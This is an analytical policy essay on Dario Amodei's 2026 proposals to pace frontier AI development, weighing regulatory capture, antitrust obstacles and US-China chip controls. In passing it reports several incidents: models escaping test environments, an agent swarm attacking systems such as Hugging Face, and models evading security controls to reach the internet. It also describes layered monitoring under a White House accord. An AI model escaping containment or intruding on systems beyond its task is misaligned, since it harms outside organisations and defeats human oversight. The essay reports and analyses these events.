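In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing of AI models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The next month, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI might advance faster than anyone's ability to control it. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked for American support for an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown, but did not yet ask for a slowdown itself.

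Accidents then made the subject urgent. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In another incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) described on 11 September a staff meeting at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

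Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a more capable swarm with similar faults might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

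His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of "unchecked" progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed within hours. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman also warned against concentrating AI power among a few entities. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented. According to Parekh's summary, Washington called the whole thing a hoax.

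The White House did, however, want its own agreement. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with executives of the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, a second internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and an independent committee of the board oversees the system. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Huang could sign it despite his dissent two weeks earlier because it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI or how many chips they use.

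In his sequel of 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for much more. He named five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Congress may be more receptive from January, when Democrats take control of both houses. But a bill would still need the signature of a president who prefers self-policing, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override a veto.

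### Who pays for each provision

Parekh notes that the draft law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table shows who each measure binds and who would check compliance.

| Provision | Who is bound | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| **White House Accord** | The six signatories, voluntarily | A second internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| **Risk assessments** | Frontier companies, whenever they start training a model or using it internally | Evaluators or regulators, who see the sensitive details |
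| **Testing and auditing** | Frontier companies | Government agencies or testers they license |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily, all frontier companies under the law | Outside groups such as METR |
| **Speed limit on self-improvement** | Anthropic voluntarily, all frontier companies under the law | Chiefly the embedded evaluators |
| **Capability thresholds** | Frontier companies | A qualified agency |

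The accord places little burden on its signatories, because large companies already have auditors and boards. For now, it doesn't affect new entrants. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If that happened, future entrants would have to follow standards that six established companies had written without them.

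The cost of risk assessments, tests and audits depends more on the model than on the size of the company. If they cost $50 million per frontier model, a leader that spends $5 billion on a model would pay about 1% more, as would a close rival with a similar budget. An entrant that had raised $500 million for its first frontier model would pay 10% more. Waiting for approval would also hurt the entrant, which has no older products to sell in the meantime.

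The power to block a model could work against the leader. The leader usually reaches a dangerous capability first, so it would be the first to have a model blocked, and its rivals could catch up while it improved its safeguards. They might also learn from its case what the testers require. Embedded evaluators similarly put the leader most at risk, because it has the most valuable secrets for an evaluator to leak.

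Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The effect of this speed limit depends on whether the law compares each model with all existing models or only with the same company's previous one. Suppose the wait is 90 days and the leader finishes a model 90 days before its closest rival finishes an equally good one. Under the first definition, only the leader has to wait, so both companies can start using their new models this way on the same day. Under the second, both must wait, and the leader keeps its 90-day head start. An entrant far behind would avoid the wait under the first definition but not under the second, unless the law exempted it as too far from the frontier.

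Parekh reports that Amodei considered two methods for the last principle, pacing the frontier. The first, a cap on the computing power used for capability research, would most hurt the companies with the most chips and would reduce demand for Nvidia's products. Amodei now prefers the second, capability thresholds, under which an agency would block the training or deployment of models whose safety had not kept up with their capability. He argues that thresholds reward companies for making models safer instead of merely slowing the companies down.

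Thresholds help followers because they resemble a common ceiling, but they also favour whichever company is best at satisfying the agency, and Anthropic has specialised in safety since its founding. An entrant would have no compliance burden until it came near a threshold. It would then have to develop safeguards that had taken the established companies years, unless those companies had published theirs. Amodei says he wants other companies to adopt Anthropic's published safety methods, and publication would lower this barrier considerably.

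In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage". This is plausible for the leader if every company slows by the same proportion. It cannot be true of every company, because the leader's advantage is the gap its rivals want to close. The claim also depends on companies outside the agreement staying too far behind to take customers from those inside it.

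### Rules that raise rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Suppose a regulation adds $1 to the leader's cost of serving a customer and $3 to its rivals'. If the rivals' costs determine the market price, the price may rise by close to $3, and the leader earns up to $2 more on each customer it keeps. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable from the start, even if no rival goes out of business, whereas selling below cost to drive out competitors means losing money first and hoping to recover it later.

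An older example comes from American coal mining. Oliver Williamson argued in 1968 that large, mechanised mines could gain from a high industry-wide wage, because smaller mines employed more workers per ton of coal. The large mines paid more, but their competitors' costs rose more.

Regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator, is a related danger. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies with a great deal at stake will organise and lobby, while millions of consumers who each lose a little will not. The regulator may also depend on the industry for information and for its staff's next jobs. A rule can raise rivals' costs even under an honest regulator, but a captured one can also favour the leader by enforcing a sensible rule selectively.

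Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018 and provides some of the best evidence on whether compliance rules favour large companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

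The GDPR also discouraged new apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and find that half as many new apps entered the store after it took effect.

Regulation can burden mid-sized companies more than small ones, however. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi and Zhang, 2022) uses data on occupations to estimate that American employers spend an average of 1.34% of their wage bill on following rules. The share was highest at workplaces with about 500 employees. Many American rules exempt small employers, and the largest employers can spread the cost over more staff.

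The GDPR applies to businesses of nearly every size, whereas Amodei's law would cover only a handful. Its threshold might resemble that of California's SB 53, a 2025 law he wants to strengthen, whose heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a rule would not apply to a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model. It would most affect companies large enough to be covered but not large enough to bear the costs easily, and these are also the companies most likely to challenge the leader. Exempting small developers therefore protects competition in the wider AI industry more than competition at the frontier.

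### The critics and the replies

Karpf grants that Amodei is probably sincere. He objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Anthropic can revise them if they get in its way. He also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who have influence because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines.

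Karpf then asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator doing similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that salary would eventually apply for a job there, while one paid a comparable salary by people invested in Anthropic would not be independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001.

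Amodei's November proposal addresses part of this criticism. It goes far beyond self-regulation, since evaluators would have a legal mandate and government agencies could block a training run. It does not solve the problem of how evaluators are paid. A levy on all frontier companies, collected and distributed by a public body, would at least stop a company from choosing and paying its own evaluators.

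Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could enforce existing law much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm they cause. This approach is attractive because the companies had no part in writing those laws, which already apply to the leader as much as to anyone else. But liability mostly takes effect after the harm is done. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one.

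Amodei's position on liability is closer to Khan's than the charge of capture would suggest. He writes that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas (quoted with approval in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that wanted regulation mainly as a shield would ask for the opposite on both points. Differing state laws can still favour a company with a large legal department, so his stance does not settle whether the charge is right.

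In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), written well before the pacing essays, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz argue that government policy tends to favour large incumbents, which can afford lobbyists and compliance staff, over the small companies that might displace them. The evidence on app makers supports them. But their firm invests in start-ups, including AI developers, and earns more if those companies grow quickly under light regulation. Huang has a similar interest, because Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown might leave unsold. These interests are a reason to check the critics' claims as carefully as Amodei's.

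Others doubt the danger itself. In *The real AI fight* (2023), the writer Cory Doctorow argued that people who fear superintelligence and people who long for it both overestimate AI's power, and that their quarrel distracts from the harm AI companies already do. Trent calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. A warning that a product could end the world does suggest that the product is powerful, and investors may draw that conclusion.

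This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. Outsiders can investigate these incidents, which are poor advertising to customers who care about security. Amodei acknowledges that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and caused minimal economic damage, so his forecast of something far worse remains a judgement. But the danger could be real even if he would profit from a particular remedy, so his interests are a better reason to distrust his choice of rules than to dismiss his account of the danger.

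Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices to avoid losing recruits and customers. He concedes that this works best if Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is greater than Amodei does, objects that Anthropic therefore also draws its rivals into a faster race to superintelligence, although by Amodei's own account it could have some of the same influence from second place.

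### Why competitors may not simply agree

Even if every frontier company wanted a slowdown, American competition law might forbid them to arrange one. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement to fix prices or limit output as illegal without asking whether it did any good, and a pact to train fewer models or release them later looks much like a limit on output. Companies that violate the Act can face criminal fines, their executives can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

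An older case shows the difficulty. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The defendants settled and promised to stop. The government objected that competitors had jointly slowed down a technology, although in that case the technology would have protected the public.

In the other case, the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, and argued that cheap bids would lead to careless and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, because the Sherman Act does not let competitors justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Laboratories that agreed to slow down because racing makes AI dangerous would offer much the same defence.

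The law leaves room for many other forms of cooperation. Courts usually weigh the benefits of common technical standards against their effect on competition, so companies can probably agree on how to test a model or report an accident. Amodei's second step combines such standards with limits on the rate of progress, and the limits create most of the legal risk. He acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

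A company may also slow down on its own and take its rivals' behaviour into account when it does. The kind of pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which each firm watches the other and responds, need not involve an agreement. But companies that arranged to exchange details of their unreleased models in order to pace each other might create evidence of one. Altman said publicly that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That is correct for OpenAI's own training schedule, but not for one that it negotiates with Google.

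The president's signature on the accord does not change this. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that government officials' approval does not protect an agreement that Congress has not authorised. The accord's signatories can safely use their regular meetings to compare auditing methods, but they would take a serious risk by discussing when to train their next models.

Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle in two ways. It could limit the pace of AI development itself, as Amodei proposed in November. Companies would need no exemption to obey such a law, because obeying a law is not conspiracy, and they may legally lobby for it together even if it would hurt their competitors. Or Congress could let the companies negotiate limits and exempt their agreements from antitrust law. The exemption would have to cover agreements on training dates, waiting periods and capability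 thresholds. To prevent abuse, it would also have to exclude agreements on prices, wages and the division of customers, and require a government official to attend the negotiations.

The Defense Production Act provides a precedent for an antitrust exemption. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government used it to let medical suppliers coordinate under official supervision, with a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. An American exemption would not bind the European Union, which has its own ban on such agreements, so companies that sell in Europe would need approval there too.

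In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable because an exemption would let the largest companies meet legally without their smaller competitors or their customers. It is most convincing for safety research and testing, where companies can already do a great deal together without one. A joint limit on speed does carry legal risk, but a limit set directly by law seems a better solution than an exemption because the companies would not be setting the terms among themselves.

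### What companies have done since September

Anthropic has done the most, at least in public. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and has postponed pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, for its next generation from November to January at the earliest. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others.

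Amodei calls the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be half of it. Yet Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh, so investors did not seem to regard the measures as very costly, though one morning's trading can reflect other news. A delay in pretraining also does not stop Anthropic from improving its existing models.

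BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for capability research, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way, accepting a much stricter limit if its rivals had to accept it too. A company also risks little by asking for a strict law while Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months.

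OpenAI has also paused. Heath reported its August pause, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that it delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got round security controls and reached the internet. OpenAI's pauses followed specific failures, while Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's. OpenAI also postponed its public share sale, citing its safety work, while Anthropic went ahead with its own in November. Not all of OpenAI's restraint was about safety, since Siddiqui reports that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan in September because it was short of computing power.

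On the same day as Amodei's sequel, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would raise these limits only as safeguards were shown to work. Such a common ceiling suits followers better than an equal speed limit. But Parekh points out that OpenAI names no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. A company that exceeded the limit would face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

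Other companies have shown fewer signs of slowing down. The day before Amodei asked for a speed limit on AI that improves AI, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest advance in its Gemini models, as Constantin notes. Anthropic itself had said a few weeks earlier that AI was speeding up its research enough to cross a threshold the company had set in advance. The voluntary delays so far amount to weeks or months, whereas the common rule in Gan's model added more than four years. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The company will decide in January whether its progress on safety is good enough to start training.

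## Slowdown proposals and chip controls between the United States and China

The last step of Amodei's September plan is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. In the same essay he urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted action against chip smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that he expected such measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". China would therefore have to accept a joint limit with a party that was trying to slow it down.

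Anthropic wanted these controls well before it proposed a slowdown. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. In January 2026 the US government set conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), exporters had to certify that American customers would still have enough supply, and an outside tester in the United States had to check the chips first. Amodei opposed the sales under any conditions and compared them to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). This history makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the slowdown as an excuse for chip controls. It also suggests Anthropic would want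 the controls even if nobody slowed down.

### How a lead makes room for a slowdown

Amodei wrote that democracies' slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes the passage and attacks it. The argument has four premises:

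1. Slower American progress would leave time for safety work that greatly reduces the danger.
2. A Chinese lead would be dangerous, because Chinese developers would take risks that American ones avoid, or because China could dominate democracies militarily.
3. China will not slow down just because the United States does.
4. Chip controls slow China more than they slow the United States.

If the first three are true, the United States can slow down only until China catches up. If the fourth is also true, chip controls delay that.

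Let *L* be the American lead in months of full-speed progress, *u* the American speed during the slowdown and *v* the Chinese speed, both as fractions of full American speed. China catches up after *L*/(*v* − *u*) months. The extra time the United States has gained by then, compared with making the same progress at full speed, is

*L*(1 − *u*)/(*v* − *u*).

If China keeps going at full speed (*v* = 1), this equals *L* no matter how much the United States slows down, so a seven-month lead gives seven months. The table shows what happens if the United States slows to half speed and chip controls also slow China.

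| China's speed | China catches up after | Extra time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 14 months | 7 months |
| **80%** | 23 months | 12 months |
| **65%** | 47 months | 23 months |
| **50%** | Never | No limit |

To gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, the United States would have to slow China by a fifth to a third. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American technology controls, estimates that strict enforcement would widen the gap in computing power in 2027 from 6-fold to 12-fold. If that halved the chips available to Chinese researchers, Parrack's estimate of how research speeds up with computing power implies that they would work at about 70% of their former speed. By this rough calculation, the United States would gain about a year and a half, which makes the argument plausible.

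The third premise is doubtful. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. The United States could then slow down by more than its lead even without chip controls. Amodei's proposals against theft and distillation would weaken this effect. They would slow China overall but make its speed depend less on America's.

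Critics have also challenged the second premise. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and points out that drones also require factories, minerals and energy. Shultz objects that Amodei gives no evidence that Chinese developers care less about alignment. The escapes and attacks that prompted the 2026 debate happened at American companies, though Chinese companies may have disclosed less. These objections weaken the premise but don't refute it, because an American government could still reasonably refuse to risk finding out what a Chinese lead would mean.

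Washington is divided over the fourth premise. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, and others argue that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance and give up the influence that comes from selling it chips. Rhodium Group compares strict enforcement with a more transactional policy that would let Chinese companies rent American computing power through large American cloud providers. For each policy, the table shows how many times as much computing power the United States would have as Chinese companies.

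| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transactional** | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| **Strict enforcement** | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement leaves a wider gap in every column. But if it also causes Chinese production to grow fast, the fair comparison for 2030 is between strict enforcement with fast growth and a transactional policy with slow growth, and the gap is 5-fold in both cases. The controls would then have gained a few years, which might be enough if those are the dangerous years and American companies use them to slow down. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy between the two is most likely.

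### Leverage, and the cost in trust

Supporters can also argue that the controls give Washington bargaining power. A follower that expects to fall further behind has more reason to accept a freeze, and it may accept limits in return for chips. But the United States cannot both keep the controls to protect its room to slow down and trade them for China's signature. It could keep them until inspections were working and then lift them, but Amodei's call in November to maintain them suggests that they would stay. The threat that Goldstein and Salib recommend is different because its purpose is a mutual deal.

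The case against the combination has premises of its own:

1. China will sign a joint limit only if it expects to be better off than without one.
2. The United States is restricting China's chips in order to widen its own lead.
3. A joint limit would hold China at the resulting distance, and China could not count on the United States to lift the restrictions later.

If all three are true, China has little reason to sign. The first is hard to dispute, but being better off includes being safer. A Chinese government that feared losing control of AI might accept a limit even from second place. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. But in a stag hunt, each side must expect the other to hold back, and a stated plan to widen the lead weakens that expectation.

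The third premise would fail if China could rely on the restrictions ending on a set date or after a successful inspection. The argument is therefore strong against open-ended controls but weaker against controls that an agreement would remove.

Chip controls could also provoke the conflict they are meant to guard against. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, *Foreign Policy* magazine's research arm, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became lasting. This is Powell's commitment problem with China as the declining state, and chip controls would speed up its decline.

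### The replies from China

Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, responded on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound governance of AI, and that all parties should promote AI's open and inclusive development (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Guo neither accepted a slowdown nor denied that AI was dangerous.

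The commerce ministry was harsher. It saw the essay as "further proof" that the United States wants technological hegemony in AI, according to Stan, who cites the state-run newspaper Global Times. Stan notes that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy.

A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial said Amodei's real aim was "to attempt to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". It also warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, so even this hostile editorial accepted that the risk exists.

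The newspaper's reporters quoted several researchers and analysts, who made different objections:

- **Xiang Ligang**, a technology policy observer, called Amodei's rhetoric "inappropriate," "groundless," and "hostile". He saw a contradiction between asking for China's cooperation and openly seeking to widen the American lead.
- **Xin Qiang**, of Fudan University, said that AI governance should not become a tool to lock in existing technological advantages.
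- **Xiao Qian**, of Tsinghua University, said that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models.
- **Liu Shaoshan**, a Shenzhen robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its valuation. He added that people should take the long-term risks seriously.
- **Ma Jihua**, a telecoms analyst, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company really would.
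- **Li Yong**, of the China Association of International Trade, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose investments had not given them an overwhelming edge.
- **Zhou Mi**, of a research academy under the commerce ministry, said that Americans expect other countries to treat them as they would treat others.

The last three spoke to Qi, and Xin spoke to Chen. A state newspaper chose all seven, so their agreement is weak evidence of the range of opinion in China. Xiang's and Xin's objections are the strongest because they concern the terms and would hold even if Amodei were entirely sincere. Anthropic has already postponed its next round of pretraining, which counts against Ma's prediction, though the delay is only a matter of weeks.

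On the weekend that Amodei's essay appeared, China's minister of state security published his own essay about the dangers of AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister listed six main risks, including a threat to the security of the country's political regime, so Chinese leaders have their own reason to restrain AI. But a government that fears losing power may care more about what chatbots tell citizens than about how fast laboratories do research.

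### Washington's refusal and the September summit

President Trump also rejected the slowdown. He said in mid-September that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger, that the United States was leading China, and that "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they create, but thought staying ahead of China was important.

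In Britain, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Leavy and the Global Times could each be right about a different version of the plan. China would gain if the United States slowed down alone and chips got past the controls. If both countries slowed down and the controls worked, China would fall further behind than under an equal limit without controls.

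Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington later that month. Fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The main known result for AI safety is a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay. If an AI system escaped in one country and attacked networks in the other, the hotline could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. The hotline does not limit anyone's AI capabilities, so it does not change the gap between the two countries.

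The hotline is some evidence against the view that hostile language makes cooperation impossible. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser called it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had labelled it a "grave danger". The two governments agreed on the hotline within weeks. But a hotline requires far less trust than a limit on training. Amodei himself told CBS News that the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI for making biological weapons, which, like the hotline, would not change which country leads in AI.

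In November the US Commerce Department tightened the chip controls, days before Trump left to meet Xi again in Shenzhen. According to Rhodium Group, the new rule stops Chinese developers from renting American computing power in foreign data centres and requires licences for five countries where the risk of diversion is high. Washington has adopted much of what Amodei wanted done to China but has not limited how fast American companies develop AI. Nothing suggests that officials planned the rule as half of Amodei's bargain, but a Chinese negotiator would notice the imbalance.

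### Amodei's condition for a pause

On 6 December Amodei wrote on X that the United States should pause AI development only as part of a global move that included China. He put the chances of China joining at "very low", but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, adds that the pause would have to be verifiable. A week earlier, Amodei had called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His low odds are consistent with "infeasible", but "undesirable" is harder to reconcile with his support for trying.

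Verification would protect each side from secret work by the other, and China's participation would preserve the American lead. Xin's objection would remain, because even a perfectly verified freeze would keep China behind.

Amodei thinks a more realistic outcome is that democracies constrain China through security measures and export controls, while China limits its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party. Both sides would then slow down without having to trust each other. The state security minister's essay gives this idea some support. But without an agreement there would be no inspectors, so American officials could not tell whether China was holding back by choice or because it lacked chips. If it lacked chips, it would speed up as soon as it could make enough of its own.

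### What China offers other countries

China has its own plans for coordination. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely home. The initiative calls for keeping AI under human control and respecting every country's equal right to develop it. It opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures that hold other countries back. In July 2026, China's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, Jia Guide, presented it as a way to share AI's benefits and bridge the divide between countries.

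These principles favor a country that is behind, just as a freeze favors the leader. A rule against withholding technology would help China get chips now, while it is behind. China's record is mixed, since in 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which other countries need to make electronics and weapons. The rule would be more convincing if China also applied it to the materials in which it leads.

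The proposed organization could help countries that have no frontier laboratory and little say in an agreement between Washington and Beijing. It could also entrench China as their supplier. A host government can influence an organization's staff and agenda, and if members trained their engineers on Chinese systems and wrote Chinese technical standards into their laws, switching to another supplier would become expensive. Amodei's coalition of democracies, which would share benefits with countries that support its strategy, carries the same risk. In both cases, the risk depends partly on whether members can use a rival's technology without losing their membership.

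Open-weight models are China's most tangible offer. JPMorgan, which Qi quotes, judged that the summer's releases from Moonshot and Z.ai "landed close to the US capability frontier" and were free to download and much cheaper to run. A government that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if relations with China worsen, whereas a company that sells access through its own servers can end that access at any time.

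Many Chinese researchers seem to believe in this openness. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a viral post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who wants everyone to have the most advanced AI openly and cheaply and especially does not want Anthropic to control it. Liu expects AI to match his own specialist work within a year, but he keeps building it because other companies would do so anyway. American companies give the same reason when they say they cannot slow down alone.

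Open models can still help to entrench a leader. Users depend on the developer for the next version, and they need chips to run it. A free model also makes it harder for a company in a third country to earn enough to build its own. A leader gives up more than a follower does by publishing its weights, because its best model is worth more if nobody else has it, so a Chinese company that took the lead might stop publishing.

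Releasing models openly also conflicts with a slowdown, because nobody can recall a downloaded model and users can remove its safeguards. An agreement would probably have to restrict open releases above some level of capability, which would mainly constrain Chinese companies. China could reasonably see the restriction as one more American advantage, even if safety required it.

### Telling safety from containment

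A government can want both safety and dominance, so the useful evidence of its priorities is what it gives up when the two conflict. Statements and agreements that require little sacrifice are weak evidence. As an illustration, suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be mainly interested in safety or in dominance. If a safety-focused government would agree to a hotline 90% of the time and a dominance-focused one 80% of the time, seeing the government agree should raise the observer's probability that it is safety-focused only from 50% to 53%. If the government instead made a large sacrifice that a safety-focused government would make 60% of the time and a dominance-focused one 10% of the time, the probability should rise to 86%.

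Amodei's own argument suggests a sacrifice to look for from the United States. If a lead is valuable because it makes room for caution, American companies should slow down more as their lead grows. If chip controls lengthened the lead from seven months to 14, the formula would allow twice as much extra time for safety work. The controls would be serving their stated purpose if American companies used that time, but would only be widening the lead if the companies kept going at full speed.

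American officials could also state what China would have to do for the controls to end. They have reason to name conditions China can meet if they want a safety agreement, and to keep the conditions vague or add new ones after China complies if they want containment. Limits on chips for large training runs are easier to justify on safety grounds than limits that also keep AI out of Chinese hospitals and factories, though the same chips can often be used for both purposes.

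China could show sincerity by keeping its laboratories below a capability level they could otherwise reach and letting outsiders check. Reporting its own accidents over the hotline would be a smaller but still informative step, because each report would expose a weakness. If China refused to admit inspectors, its reasons would be ambiguous, since even a government that was complying might fear spies. It would be harder to excuse refusing narrow checks that revealed little beyond compliance.

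An offer to exchange chips for inspections would test both governments. If Washington offered to lift controls in stages as inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to a limit, and Beijing refused, containment would no longer convincingly explain the refusal. If Beijing offered the same exchange and Washington refused even though its own experts considered the checks adequate, the Chinese critics would have much better evidence of containment than a chief executive's essay.

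## Terms that would stop an agreement from favouring the leader

Any pact on AI, including an exchange of chips for inspections, can succeed only if the leader prefers it to continuing to race and the follower prefers it to staying out.

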